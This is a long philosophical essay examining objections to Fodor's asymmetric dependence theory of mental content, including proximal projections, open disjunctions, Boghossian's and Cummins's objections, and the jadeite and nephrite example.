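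Unlike the retinal image, the electrode does not lie on the route from the dog to "X". Dogs would go on causing "X" if the electrode were taken out, and neither the dog law nor the electrode law depends on the other, so the electrode is not a rival content. But the electrode law does not depend on the image law either, and if the electrode acts on the neurons of "X" themselves, it does not depend on the law for the last cause in the visual chain. So for someone in whom an electrode has produced "X", nothing meets the dependence requirement. Fodor offered only a sufficient condition, so this does not refute him in the way that a wrong content would, but the thinkers he wanted to explain may not meet his condition. The Encyclopedia, which takes the objection from a later paper by Adams and Aizawa, concludes that if nearly every brain event can be induced this way, the condition would rarely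 or never be satisfied and would have little bearing on cognitive science.

That conclusion is too strong, because Fodor's requirement concerns only things that *actually* cause "X". Few people have had an electrode near the relevant neurons, and merely possible stimulation is irrelevant to the requirement. Robert Rupert's best test theory, which takes the content of a natural-kind symbol to be whatever has most efficiently triggered it during the thinker's life, gains the same advantage by counting only actual episodes. On Rupert's view, drugs matter little even when people take them, since LSD is likely to trigger different symbols on different occasions. Fodor could say something similar. If a drug or a blow produces "X" only by chance, no law connects it with "X", so there is no further law that has to depend on the law for dogs.

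A well-placed electrode, by contrast, produces "X" reliably. Suppose a surgeon stimulates the observer's neurons once, producing "X", and then removes the electrode. The observer recognizes dogs as well as before and makes the same mistakes about foxes. But "X" met the dependence requirement with respect to electrodes before the operation, and not after it. It is hard to believe that a single pulse of current could remove the only explanation of why her thoughts are about dogs.

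One could add a condition to exclude causes like the electrode. If the condition counts only causes that work through the senses, it also excludes the daydream about old westerns that brings horses to mind, a case Fodor's theory was supposed to accommodate. If it counts causes that work through perception or thought, we need to explain what makes a process thought without mentioning content. Under either version, the retinal image would remain a candidate for the symbol's content, because the image is part of the sensory route.

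Ted Warfield defended Fodor by reinterpreting one of the theory's conditions and adding another. In *"X" Means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics* (1994), Adams and Aizawa replied that they had already suggested both changes and that neither saves the theory.

Uslu offers a different reply, arguing that drugs and electrodes are only secondary causes. On this view, a drug could not make someone think of a cow if they did not know what it is like to see one, so the drug's power depends on the connection with cows. Uslu compares this to the thought experiment about Mary, who has lived in a black and white room and cannot imagine red until she sees a tomato. The comparison may show that people need experience of cows before they can think of them. But that is a dependence on the past, and Fodor requires a synchronic one. Once the neurons are in place, the electrode makes them fire whether or not cows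 still can. In one sense, the firing would not count as a thought of a cow without the connection to cows, but relying on that sense uses the symbol's meaning to establish the dependence that was supposed to explain that meaning.

### Which premises can a defender deny?

In *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, Greenberg argues that such failures are to be expected because, in general, part of the mechanism behind the supposedly content-fixing law plays no role in the mechanisms behind the symbol's other laws. Removing that part eliminates the one law and leaves the others in place. In the single-route case, the mechanism for dogs includes light travelling from the dog to the eye, which the mechanism for the image does not. The mechanism for the electrode shares even less with the one for dogs, perhaps only the neurons of "X". To resist this argument, a defender has to explain why removing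 the unshared part is not a fair way to eliminate the law for dogs, which is the dispute over what breaking a law involves.

Another response is to restrict what can count as a content. Rupert's theory assigns only natural kinds, and the Encyclopedia suggests that it might exclude sensory projections because they are not natural kinds. Fodor would have to exclude the image from the list of causes as well as from the possible meanings of "X", since it would otherwise remain a cause of "X" that does not depend on dogs. Boghossian's working version of the theory does this by comparing distal causes only with other distal causes, but he adopts it after provisionally accepting Fodor's reply about the variety of sensory routes. Without that reply, the restriction would be a stipulation, and it would need a definition of "distal". If a distal cause is any cause outside the body, the pattern of light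 just in front of the observer's eye also counts, and Fodor's test would favor it over the dog because it is nearer to "X". Fodor cannot simply give up the preference for nearer causes, because it is also what stopped "smoke" from meaning fire.

A defender could also accept the result for creatures that have only one sensory route, since perhaps an animal with a single fixed trigger represents only that trigger. Fodor complained that theories based on natural selection cannot determine whether a frog that snaps at flies represents flies or little black things, and he thought that a good theory should. If the frog's snapping has a single sensory cause, his own test implies that the symbol represents the last event in the frog's nervous system before the symbol, rather than the fly, the little black thing or even the dark patch on the frog's retina. Accepting that a frog represents dark patches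 on its retina is a modest concession, but if its symbols represent their own immediate triggers, the frog can never be mistaken.

The remaining premise is that there is only one route. Fodor denied this for people, arguing that almost any glimpse or whiff of a cow can lead a suitably informed observer to think of one. This was part of his 1990 case against the proximal reading of his theory. Adams and Aizawa challenged his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997).

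## Do many sensory routes restore the distal object?

The single-route argument does not carry over directly to real observers, because no single image or sound lies on every path from dogs to "X". Even a chewed slipper can lead someone to conclude that a dog has been there. Fodor thought this variety of routes was enough to keep his condition from selecting a proximal cause.

### The open-disjunction reply

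Fodor gives the reply in "A Theory of Content, II", in a passage that Boghossian quotes at length. Fodor imagines an objector who says that cows would not cause cow-thoughts unless they produced some projection or other, such as a whiff or a glimpse. The law connecting cows with cow-thoughts would then depend asymmetrically on a law connecting this disjunction of projections with cow-thoughts.

Fodor argues that the list of projections is an open disjunction, an "or" list that nobody can complete. Recognizing a cow can draw on any amount of background theory, and for a suitably informed observer "the barest whiff or glimpse of cow can do the job". A farmer may think of a cow on hearing a gate rattle at milking time, and a vet on reading a figure in a laboratory report. Almost any sensory pattern might lead some thinker from a cow to a thought of one. Fodor concludes that there is probably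 no way to specify the proximal stimulations on which the law for cows is supposed to depend, unless the objector may appeal to open disjunctions.

Boghossian takes the principle behind this to be that a primitive symbol cannot refer to an open disjunction of properties. A primitive symbol is one that is not built out of other symbols, whereas a symbol for brown cows might be built out of symbols for brown things and for cows. The principle has some appeal because a law is supposed to connect one property with another, and the rattle of a gate and a figure in a report seem to have nothing in common except that each can make someone think of a cow.

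The claim about background theory comes from W. V. Quine, who held, following Pierre Duhem, that statements about the world are tested against evidence together, not one at a time. What a rattling gate is evidence for therefore depends on what else one believes. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor accepted this holism as an account of how people ordinarily form beliefs but denied that meaning is also holistic. In his view, one can have the concept of water without the concept of H2O, even though water is H2O. So the theories that lead the farmer and the vet to their thoughts are not part of what those thoughts mean. The two can mean the same animal while relying on entirely different evidence, and the animal is the obvious thing for their thoughts to have in common.

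Jacob also notes that Fodor did not extend this holism to the mind's input systems, such as early vision, which he took to be modular and therefore largely unaffected by a person's general beliefs. If an input system produces a symbol for a looming shape without drawing on any beliefs, the list of patterns that trigger the symbol may be short and closed. The same may be true of all the symbols of a simple animal. The reply gives no reason to think that such symbols have distal content.

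### Which two reasons did Fodor give?

Adams and Aizawa identified two reasons in Fodor's essay for denying that his theory gives symbols proximal content. The passage about open disjunctions begins "It might still be said, however", so it seems to answer an objection to an earlier argument of Fodor's. That argument was presumably about particular projections. If cows can cause the cow-symbol by many routes, they can still cause it when any one route is closed, so the law for cows does not depend on the law for any particular whiff or glimpse. An objector can then propose the whole list of projections as the symbol's content, and the open-disjunction reply is meant to rule this out.

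On this reconstruction, Fodor's first reason does defeat the claim that "X" means one particular retinal image. Adams and Aizawa concede this in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories. If a certain doggish look stopped causing "X", other projections might sustain the connection between dogs and "X". But they argue that having many routes changes the problem without solving it. The law for dogs can also fail while all the laws for projections hold, since dogs might stop producing any of the usual projections. And the law for a doggish look can fail without affecting the law for a doggish sound. There is then no law on which all the others depend, so "X" has no meaning.

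This answer also weakens the second reason, because it does not rely on a disjunction. It treats each look and each sound as a separate cause of "X", and the dependence requirement applies to every actual cause. These causes remain even if the open disjunction is excluded from the possible contents of "X".

### A case with two routes

For simplicity, suppose that dogs cause "X" in an observer by only two routes, either by casting a certain image on the retina, L, or by producing a certain pattern of vibration at the eardrum, S. Each is sufficient for "X" on its own. The table lists four changes, three in the observer and one in dogs.

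| Change | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Does L still cause "X"? | Does S still cause "X"? | Does at least one of L and S still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer stops responding to L | Yes, by S | No | Yes | Yes |
| Observer stops responding to S | Yes, by L | Yes | No | Yes |
| Observer stops responding to L and S | No | No | No | No |
| Dogs stop producing L and S | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

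The top row confirms Fodor's point about particular projections. The observer no longer responds to the look of a dog, but a bark still brings dogs to mind, so the dog law does not depend on the law for L. The second row shows the same for S.

The bottom row is a problem for Fodor. If dogs came to look and bleat like sheep, an old photograph of a dog or a recording of barking would still cause "X", so the laws for L and S would hold even though the dog law failed. Fodor requires the law for every other actual cause of "X" to depend on the dog law. L and S are actual causes of "X", so this requirement is not met, and dogs are not the dependence base.

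The disjunction "L or S" is a better candidate. Whenever neither L nor S can cause "X", dogs can't either. But dogs can lose their power to cause "X" while L and S keep theirs, and either projection can lose its power while the other keeps its own. The laws for dogs, L and S therefore all depend asymmetrically on the law for "L or S", so the disjunction is the dependence base. Fodor's 1987 rule for disjunctive symbols gives the same answer more directly, since neither L nor S depends on the other.

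This result relies on a lenient reading of the disjunctive law, on which it holds as long as at least one of L and S causes "X". That reading fits the objector's claim that dogs need some projection or other. But the earlier argument that "X" does not mean dog-or-fox used a stricter reading, on which the disjunctive law fails as soon as either member loses its power. Fodor has reason to insist on the stricter reading, because on the lenient one the law for dogs-or-foxes holds exactly when the law for dogs does, so neither depends asymmetrically on the other. Here the stricter reading rules out "L or S" as the base but does not make dogs the base. It rules out "L or S" because the disjunctive law now fails in the top two rows, where dogs still cause "X".

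Fodor therefore faces a dilemma. If disjunctions of projections can be contents, "X" means L-or-S. The token that the fox causes at dusk is then true, as it was with a single route, and so is a token caused by a recording of barking. If such disjunctions cannot be contents, whether because they are open or because of the stricter reading, nothing meets the condition. L and S each fail because the other does not depend on it, and dogs fail because neither projection depends on them. Adding smells, paw prints and chewed slippers would only add more laws of the same kind.

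The second half of the dilemma does not refute Fodor's sufficient condition, but it implies that the condition is rarely met. The Encyclopedia concludes that if our connections with the world run through sensory projections, as they normally do, the theory would apply to far fewer cases than intended.

### How open is the list?

Someone might try to avoid the second half of the dilemma by denying that the list of projections is open. Fodor's argument concerns what might prompt some thinker on some occasion. But his laws concern an individual's symbols, as Greenberg pointed out in another context, and the dependence among those laws has to hold at one time. At any moment, the observer's beliefs settle which patterns would lead her to "X". The farmer's list, for example, does not include the vet's laboratory report. If the cells in the observer's sense organs can be in only finitely many distinguishable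 states, then her list at any given moment is finite, though far too long to write down. Fodor would need to explain why such a list cannot be a content, and its length alone does not seem to be a reason.

Fodor could answer that the items on the list still have nothing in common. The objector might look for a single property that they share, and the Encyclopedia raises the possibility that "X" means some complex function of all the intermediaries between dogs and "X". The obvious candidates fail. One is being a projection of a dog, but a retinal image causes "X" because of its pattern, not *because* it came from a dog, so Fodor's "qua" clause excludes this property. Another is being a pattern that would lead this observer to "X", but that such patterns lead to "X" is true by definition and is not a law of nature. Fodor's position is stronger here than the two-route case suggests, because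 L and S were two tidy items in that case, whereas the items on an actual observer's list may be related only by her beliefs.

However, all the routes may meet in one kind of event just before "X", such as the volley of impulses considered earlier. That event would be a single proximal cause rather than a disjunction, and it would be the dependence base. Fodor's observation about background theory does not rule this out. But looks, barks and inferences from slippers might each drive the neurons of "X" through different connections, in which case the objector would again have only a disjunction of proximal causes.

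### What would a defender have to show?

For "X" to mean dog, the law for every doggish look and sound that has caused it must depend on the law for dogs. A defender therefore has to show that doggish looks and sounds cause "X" only because dogs do. Fodor's argument about open disjunctions concludes only that there is no specifiable set of projections on which the dog law depends. Even if that is true, it does not follow that the projections depend on dogs, since two laws can be independent of each other. The laws linking dogs and foxes to the shepherd's symbol for animals that worry sheep were independent in this way.

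The variety of routes does bring Fodor closer to what he needs. Suppose there were a good reason to disregard the bottom row of the table, in which dogs change and the observer does not. Dogs could then lose their power only if the observer stopped responding to both L and S. L would fail whenever the dog law failed, but the dog law would survive the failure of L by way of S. The law for L would therefore depend asymmetrically on the dog law, and so would the law for S. With a single route, the dog law and the image law would fail together. On the lenient reading, the only remaining rival to dogs would be the disjunction "L or S", which the argument about open disjunctions is designed to exclude.

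Fodor's reply therefore helps only someone who has already answered the case where dogs change their looks and voices. His passage on open disjunctions contains no argument against that case. He claims there that many different projections could mediate the connection between cows and cow-thoughts, which is just as true in a world where cows have changed.

The observer's background theory cannot give Fodor the dependence he needs, because that dependence has to be synchronic. The observer takes a certain look as a sign of a dog because she believes that dogs look like that. If dogs came to look like sheep, she would eventually find out, and the old look would no longer make her think that a dog was present. In that sense the look prompts "X" only because of what dogs are like. But finding out takes time, and on the morning after the change the old look would still prompt "X", just as Pavlov's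 bell still produced salivation at the moment when food stopped producing it. Even people who have learned what modern dogs look like still think of a dog when they see an old photograph of one.

Relying on theory raises a further problem. In a 1997 article, Cummins argued that the role of theory in perception is incompatible with causal theories of content. In the Encyclopedia's account, he begins from the claim that a causal theory needs some mechanism for detecting the referent of each primitive symbol. A finite brain can contain only finitely many such mechanisms, but people can think indefinitely many different thoughts, so thoughts must be built out of a finite stock of symbols in something like a language. He then observes that detecting dogs requires knowing, for example, that dogs have tails, fur and four legs, which in turn requires symbols for tails, fur, legs and the number four.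 A thinker must therefore already have a system of meaningful symbols to acquire the connection with dogs that is supposed to give "X" its meaning.

Fodor's condition concerns the laws that hold now, however the thinker came by them, so the argument does not show that the condition is false of a symbol already in use. Fodor also has a possible reply, because Cummins claims only that theory mediates the perception of a wide range of objects. Symbols for simple properties, such as a colour or an edge, might get their content without any theory and then be used to state theories about dogs. But these symbols are the most likely to have a short, closed list of triggers. If Fodor relies on them as a starting point, he can't use the open-disjunction reply to protect their distal content.

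### Does the reply prove too much?

Boghossian says there is room to doubt Fodor's reply, but he accepts it provisionally so that he can use its premise against Fodor's theory. He argues that if almost any theory can mediate thoughts about cows, then almost any non-cow can cause a cow-thought, given suitable background beliefs.

He illustrates the point with magpies and currawongs, two similar-looking black and white birds. Someone sees a currawong in Australia, believes there are no currawongs there, and concludes that it is a magpie. Someone else hears a currawong and believes magpies make that sound. A third person believes whatever the Pope says, and the Pope has said that this currawong is a magpie. There is no limit to the beliefs that could lead someone from a currawong, or from anything else, to the thought that a magpie is present. So it is impossible to list the non-cows that can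 cause cow-thoughts, for the same reason that it is impossible to list the projections of a cow.

At first this does not seem to be a problem for Fodor, because he meant his theory to work without any situation in which a symbol can have only one kind of cause. Boghossian argues that the theory needs such a situation anyway.

Suppose that only dogs, foxes and the question about Fido cause "X". Suppose also that in some nearby worlds foxes lose this power while dogs and the question keep it, and in others the question loses it while dogs and foxes keep it, but that no nearby world leaves dogs as the only cause, or leaves only the other causes. Boghossian argues that nothing distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the base is dogs-together-with-the-question or dogs-together-with-foxes, although dogs may seem to be the base because they cause "X" in all these worlds. The worlds show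 only that one cannot remove one minor cause without keeping the other. Showing that the other laws depend on the law for dogs, and not on one of these combinations, requires a world where only dogs cause "X".

Boghossian admits that there need not be a law for such a combination in every case, but he needs only one case, because Fodor claimed that his condition is sufficient for meaning. If dogs and the combination both qualify as bases for some symbol, the theory gives that symbol either the wrong meaning or no definite meaning. Fodor could reply that dogs cause "X" as dogs and not as part of a combination, just as he says that a wet fox does not cause it by being wet. He would then need a way to tell, without appealing to a world in which dogs act alone, that the "qua" clause favours dogs.

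Fodor accepted that there must be worlds in which only dogs cause "X", since his comparison of worlds requires one of them to be nearer than any world in which only other things cause "X". Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* quotes this requirement from Fodor's answer to an unpublished objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who pointed out that the word "cow" could have meant tree.

Replying to a talk that Boghossian gave in 1988, Fodor maintained that his theory still differed from those he had criticized. Those theories claim that a situation in which the symbol has only one cause is possible under the actual laws. Fodor claims only that such a world is nearer than certain others. It is not possible under the actual laws, since even the nearest such world breaks the law that connects the other causes with the symbol. Boghossian granted the difference but thought it irrelevant. A world that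 breaks a law of psychology can still obey the laws of physics, and his objections apply to any theory that relies on a situation with only one cause, whether or not the laws of psychology permit it.

If that is right, Fodor has to suppose a situation in which only dogs cause "X". Holism makes this very demanding, because someone in that situation must lack every belief that could lead from a non-dog to "X". There is no limit to the number of such beliefs, which include the belief that foxes are a breed of dog and the belief that a certain neighbour is always right about animals. Fodor's project also requires him to describe the situation without mentioning beliefs or what they are about. Boghossian finds it "utterly incredible" that any such description could guarantee the absence of all these beliefs.

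He adds that nobody could recognize a successful description even if someone found one by luck. Checking it would require showing that the situation described contains none of the troublesome beliefs. That would take necessary conditions for having each belief, stated in non-semantic terms, and Fodor offers only sufficient conditions for meaning. Even necessary and sufficient conditions would not be enough, because the list of beliefs to exclude is endless.

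That second argument concerns what we could know, so one might object that a theory can be true even if nobody can verify its conditions. Boghossian's answer follows from his view that such a theory has to make the link between physical facts and meaning intelligible, which a condition that happens to be sufficient for reasons nobody could appreciate would not do.

Fodor's best reply is probably that his theory does not require anyone to describe the dogs-only world. It requires only that such a world exist and be nearer than its rivals. He commended the theory for not assuming that one can specify circumstances in which only cows cause cow-thoughts. But this reply fits poorly with his treatment of sensory projections, where he argued that no one can *specify* the array of projections on which the law for cows depends. If no one needs to be able to specify the dogs-only world, then no one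 should need to be able to specify the array, as long as there is one. If the ability to specify them does matter, then Fodor's theory is in as much trouble as the proximal alternative.

The way to treat the two cases differently is to say that open disjunctions, besides being hard to list, are not properties and so cannot figure in laws. This would keep the disjunction of projections from being a content without implying anything about the dogs-only world. But it would not make doggish looks and sounds depend on dogs, so the second half of the dilemma would remain.

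The two parts of Fodor's defence are also in tension, because they require different kinds of thinker. For dogs to have an open-ended variety of routes to "X", the observer must have many beliefs and draw on them freely, so that a jingling collar or a chewed slipper can make her think of a dog. In the dogs-only world, none of her beliefs may ever lead her from anything else to "X", so a collar jingling on a cat, a slipper chewed by a fox or a passing thought about wolves must not cause "X". She could be someone who never makes a mistake and never daydreams, or someone with hardly any beliefs who responds to a few unmistakable signs. The first description relies on the truth of her thoughts, which Fodor may not assume. On the second, she has so few routes to "X" that the list of projections can be completed.

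## Which link in the chain breaks when a law breaks?

Fodor's reply about many routes would work if there were a good reason to ignore worlds in which dogs look and sound different but the observer stays the same. His account of the fox at dusk also relies on ignoring these worlds, because if dogs came to look like sheep, the fox would still produce the old doglike image and cause "X". Cummins built his main objection on this point in the chapter *Covariance II* of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989).

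### Mice, shrews and the mousey look

Cummins's example is a person who mistakes shrews for mice. Call her mental symbol for mice "M". Mice look mousey to her, and the mousey look causes "M". Shrews look mousey to her as well, so they cause "M" by way of the same look. Cummins describes them as poaching on the mice's route to the symbol. If "M" is to mean mouse, and not mouse-or-shrew, one of these conditionals has to be true and the other false:

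- The mouse conditional, which must be true: if mice did not cause "M", shrews would not cause it either.
- The shrew conditional, which must be false: if shrews did not cause "M", mice would not cause it either.

Two links connect each animal to "M", one from the animal to the mousey look and one from the look to "M", so each law can fail in two ways. The animals share the second link.

| Law that fails | How it fails | Do mice still cause "M"? | Do shrews still cause "M"? |
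|---|---|---|---|
| Mice cause "M" | The mousey look stops causing "M" | No | No |
| Mice cause "M" | Mice stop looking mousey | No | Yes |
| Shrews cause "M" | The mousey look stops causing "M" | No | No |
| Shrews cause "M" | Shrews stop looking mousey | Yes | No |

Shrews might stop looking mousey to her because she learns how they differ from mice, even if she cannot say what she has learned. Mice might stop looking mousey because a disfiguring disease spreads through the species. Cummins also suggests that either animal might become extinct, but extinction is a poor way to break a law of Fodor's kind, because mice could keep the power to cause "M" even if none were left to exercise it.

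Fodor needs the mouse law to break because the mousey look stops triggering the mouse symbol, which breaks the shrew law too. He needs the shrew law to break because shrews stop looking mousey, which leaves the mouse law intact. If the look stops triggering the symbol in both cases, each law depends on the other. If each law instead breaks because its own animal stops looking mousey, neither depends on the other. Cummins concludes that the mouse conditional is true and the shrew conditional false only if one evaluates them by different rules.

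### Can Fodor use two rules?

A defender might say that nobody has to choose a rule, because the nearest possible worlds settle how each law would fail. On this view, learning to tell shrews from mice is a small change, while breaking the link between the mousey look and "M" would be a large one, because that link is central to how the observer detects mice. Cummins replied that learning may not work so neatly. People who find out about shrews might simply become unsure about both animals, and then whatever stopped shrews from causing "M" would stop mice too. Even experts who could explain the difference might do no better than chance when they looked at an animal. Cummins compared them to doctors diagnosing diseases.

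His answer covers only kinds that people can't learn to tell apart, and most people could presumably learn to recognize a shrew. The defence has another weakness. If breaking the link between the look and "M" is too large a change to explain how shrews would stop causing "M", it is also too large to explain how mice would stop. The nearest world in which mice do not cause "M" may then be one where mice look different, and in that world shrews still cause "M". A defender could plausibly reply that altering every mouse is a bigger change than altering one person's brain. But a small brain injury that severed the look from "M" would stop both animals from causing "M", and it might be a smaller change than learning to recognize shrews, so nearness does not clearly favour Fodor.

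In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam reached a similar result with pictures of cats. Fodor must deny that cats would stop causing the word "cat" if pictures of cats stopped causing it. Putnam suggested that the nearest worlds in which pictures lose this power are those where most people have no idea what cats look like, and in those worlds cats would rarely cause the word either. He then offered Fodor the reply that some biologists would still know what cats look like, so cats would still sometimes cause the word. This may save the theory for a word that a whole community uses, but Fodor's laws concern the symbols of one thinker, who may not be one of those biologists.

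The defender could also accept the two rules, which would make the definition of asymmetric dependence a bit messy but not necessarily wrong. Cummins admitted that he had no decisive rebuttal to this, though he felt there must be one. He objected that the result would no longer explain anything and would be, at best, a technically defensible equivalence. He found it hard to believe that a symbol means mouse *because* shrews would fail to cause it if mousey looks stopped causing it, while mice would still cause it if shrews stopped looking mousey.

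A stronger rebuttal is that the theorist can't assign one rule to mice and another to shrews by name, since that would require knowing in advance which animal "M" means. The rule has to be general. It might test a candidate against a rival by supposing that the candidate's law fails at a link the two share, and that the rival's law fails at a link the candidate doesn't use. Mice pass this test against shrews, but shrews also pass it against mice, because neither animal would cause "M" if the mousey look stopped causing it, and shrews would still cause "M" if mice stopped looking mousey.

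| How mice lose the power to cause "M" | How shrews lose it | Which law depends on which? |
|---|---|---|
| The look stops working | The look stops working | Each depends on the other |
| Mice stop looking mousey | Shrews stop looking mousey | Neither depends on the other |
| The look stops working | Shrews stop looking mousey | The shrew law depends asymmetrically on the mouse law |
| Mice stop looking mousey | The look stops working | The mouse law depends asymmetrically on the shrew law |

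In the bottom row, "M" would mean shrew. The links themselves give no reason to prefer the combination in which it means mouse, so a defender of the theory has to find some other difference between the two animals.

### Does Broomhilda's training make a difference?

The difference might lie in how the thinker acquired the symbol. In Cummins's story, a child named Broomhilda practises on shrews so that she can one day catch a mouse for a potion, and nothing in her history favours either animal. Cummins concluded that Fodor's theory must make her symbol mean shrew-or-mouse, but he thought it plainly means mouse, since she makes a mistake whenever she applies it to a shrew.

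Cummins took the story to show that Fodor had the order of explanation backwards. On Fodor's account, a token caused by a shrew is false because the symbol's connection with mice is more basic than its connection with shrews. Cummins thought the token is false simply because the symbol means mouse, which it might do even if neither connection were more basic. He considered the reply that Broomhilda's symbol falls outside the theory because it is not primitive, and might be short for a description such as "the animal that works in the potion". He answered that one could invent a similar story for a symbol such as the one for puce, a purplish brown, where it is much harder to believe that the thinker relies on a description.

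Under Fodor's synchronic requirement, only Broomhilda's present dispositions count, not her training. But both animals would now cause her symbol through the same mousey look, so her laws can fail in the same four ways as the ordinary observer's. The requirement of actual history makes things worse for Fodor, because no mouse has ever caused her symbol, so mouse cannot be its content. Shrews have caused it many times, but so has the tribe's talk about mice, which would still cause it if she learned to recognize shrews for what they are, so shrews are not the dependence base either. According to Greenberg's *Thoughts Without Masters* (2010), Fodor abandoned the actual-history requirement in 1994. Without it, mice are a candidate again, but they have no advantage over shrews.

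However, Broomhilda would respond differently to the two animals if she could try them in the potion. If a shrew failed, she would stop applying her symbol to animals of that sort, and if a mouse worked, she would keep applying it. This may be the best way to understand Fodor's claim that her current dispositions make the connection with mice primary. But she would respond this way only because she believes that the animal she is looking for works in the potion, and her symbol is part of that belief.

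### Greenberg's argument from mechanisms

Cummins's argument concerns conditionals, but Fodor thought laws were more basic than conditionals. Fodor could therefore say that the mouse law is the basic one even if the conditionals do not support this. Greenberg accepts Fodor's view of laws for the sake of argument and still finds that the dependence fails.

Unlike most laws, the laws in Fodor's theory can be created or destroyed by learning, ageing or injury. Each operates through some mechanism. For the law about mice, the mechanism includes the light that mice reflect, the observer's eyes and whatever in her brain produces "M" in response to how a mouse looks.

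The mechanism matters because Fodor's laws hold only other things being equal. A mouse hidden in long grass does not cause "M", but the law survives because its mechanism is intact and the grass only interferes. If someone has no way of detecting mice at all, there is no law to interfere with. Without this distinction, a theorist could save any supposed law by blaming each failure on interference. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, whose approach Fodor endorsed, required that an interfering factor explain something besides the failure it is meant to excuse. Long grass qualifies because it hides many things besides mice. Greenberg does not know how to distinguish rigorously between interference and the absence of a law, and says that Fodor offers no help, but he argues that Fodor is committed to the distinction. If an intact mechanism keeps a law in force despite exceptions, then removing part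 of the mechanism removes the law.

Greenberg uses this principle to break only the content-fixing law, by removing the part of its mechanism that the symbol's other laws do not share. In Cummins's example, that part is whatever makes mice look mousey. But Greenberg's argument does not require the rival cause to look like a mouse, or the removable part to lie outside the thinker.

The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" causes "X" in the lawn observer because she hears and understands it, whereas dogs cause "X" through her ability to recognize them by sight, sound or smell. Suppose that an injury destroys this ability completely but leaves her hearing, memory and command of language unharmed. The question would still make her think of a dog. The earlier argument that the question depends on dogs relied on the assumption that the question would lose its power to cause "X" if dogs did.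 This is plausible if dogs never had any connection with "X", but much less so if they lose a connection they already have, which is the case that matters on a synchronic reading.

The robustness requirement, which Fodor made explicit in some versions of the theory, does not help. It guarantees at least one other law that must depend on the content-fixing law, so Greenberg's argument has something to apply to.

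### What if laws can fail only inside the thinker?

A defender could reply to both Cummins and Greenberg that when we suppose a law fails, we should perhaps change only the thinker's responses and hold the rest of the world fixed. Biology explains why mice look as they do, and psychology explains why the thinker responds to that look with "M". If the theory is about the psychological connection, it makes sense to change her psychology and leave the biology of mice alone. The same rule would apply to all laws, which would avoid Cummins's charge of using two rules.

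The restriction does not help in the case as Cummins described it, where mice and shrews both cause "M" only through the mousey look. If the observer stopped responding to the look, neither would cause "M". But suppose that mice also cause "M" by squeaking, and that shrews do not squeak in that way. If she stopped responding only to the look, shrews would no longer cause "M", but mice still would. Mice would stop causing "M" only if she stopped responding to both the look and the squeak, and then shrews would stop causing it too. The shrew law would therefore depend asymmetrically on the mouse law. So would the laws for the look and the squeak, as with a dog's look and bark. "M" could then mean mouse, unless the disjunction of look and squeak counts as a content.

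This is probably the best answer to Cummins on Fodor's behalf, but it works only if mice have every route to "M" that shrews have, and at least one more. If the observer also mistakes some noise that only shrews make for the noise of a mouse, shrews will still cause "M" after she has stopped responding to the mousey look and the mouse's squeak. The shrew law then no longer depends on the mouse law. The question about Fido is a similar case, because it causes "X" by a route that no dog uses. The injury that breaks the law for dogs is a change inside the thinker, so the restriction does not exclude it.

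The restriction also conflicts with Fodor's explanation of why "smoke" does not mean fire. His published explanation relies on a change outside the thinker, in which fire stops producing smoke. If only the thinker may change, and fire causes "smoke" only through smoke, then the laws linking fire and smoke to "smoke" fail together, and the theory no longer gives a reason to choose smoke over fire as the meaning.

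The restriction also doesn't settle which changes in the thinker to consider. The observer might learn to tell mice from shrews and then apply "M" only to shrews. Because of this change in her, mice would no longer cause "M", but shrews still would. Her response would seem odd because we already take "M" to mean mouse.

### Jadeite and nephrite

Jade is a real example of two kinds that people could not distinguish. Longy writes in *Do we need two notions of natural kind* that the word "jade" behaved in every way like a natural kind term until the 1860s, but it now applies to two chemically different kinds, jadeite and nephrite. The two are still not easy to tell apart, and Barnes, in a paper on Chinese archaeological jades, calls correct identification of the stones one of the greatest problems in studying them.

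Suppose a carver worked with both jadeite and nephrite before anyone knew they were different stones. They looked and felt alike to him, and he used one symbol, "J", for jade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law linking each stone to "J" depends on the law linking the other stone to it, so neither stone is the dependence base.

This analysis assumes that the laws fail inside the carver. They could instead fail because a stone changes. If jadeite turned brown and nephrite did not, nephrite would still cause "J", and the reverse is also true, so neither law depends on the other. The choice between these two ways of breaking the laws matters less here than it did for mice and shrews, because neither makes one stone's law depend asymmetrically on the other's. Additional routes would not create an asymmetry either, since both stones cause "J" through the same look and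 feel.

This result is not obviously bad. If the carver's symbol applied to both stones, a theory should not make it mean just one of them. If the stones change and the carver does not, neither law depends on the other, so Fodor's 1987 rule for disjunctive symbols sensibly makes "J" mean jadeite-or-nephrite. But if the mice and shrews change and the observer does not, the same rule makes "M" mean mouse-or-shrew. A defender who wants "J" to cover both stones and "M" to cover only mice would have to break the laws in different ways in the two cases, and would need a reason for the difference that did not rely on knowing what the symbols mean.

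Putnam's example of soldiers is harder for Fodor, because there is no doubt about what the word means. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier", but it does not mean soldier-or-pretender. For the dependence to be asymmetric, it must be possible for pretenders to stop causing the word while soldiers still cause it. Putnam considers a world in which people can infallibly tell soldiers from pretenders, but he thinks it is very far from ours. He suggests that if pretenders did not cause the word, this would almost certainly be because it referred to something else, and then soldiers would not cause it either. Learning to spot a particular impostor is not enough, because Fodor needs pretenders in general to stop causing the word, including those who have stolen a uniform and practised the salute.

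### The shared look as the dependence base

The look by which jadeite and nephrite both cause "J" is the one thing they share that could be the dependence base. Suppose, for simplicity, that they cause "J" only through this look.

| Change | Does jadeite still cause "J"? | Does nephrite still cause "J"? | Does the shared look still cause "J"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jadeite stops having the look | No | Yes | Yes |
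| Nephrite stops having the look | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both stones stop having the look | No | No | Yes |
| The look stops causing "J" | No | No | No |

The look would still cause "J" no matter how the stones changed, but neither stone could cause "J" if the look did not. The laws connecting the two stones to "J" therefore depend asymmetrically on the law connecting the look to "J". The look also meets Fodor's other requirements, because it actually caused "J" whenever the carver recognized a piece of jade by sight.

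The same is true of the mousey look. Mice and shrews both need it to cause "M", and it would still cause "M" if either animal, or both, came to look different. Cummins's complaint about using two rules does not apply here, because the single rule of breaking each law at the beginning of its chain makes the look the dependence base. Breaking the law for mice then means that mice stop looking mousey, and breaking the law for the look means that it stops causing "M". Neither this rule nor the rule of breaking every law at the end of its chain makes mice the dependence base.

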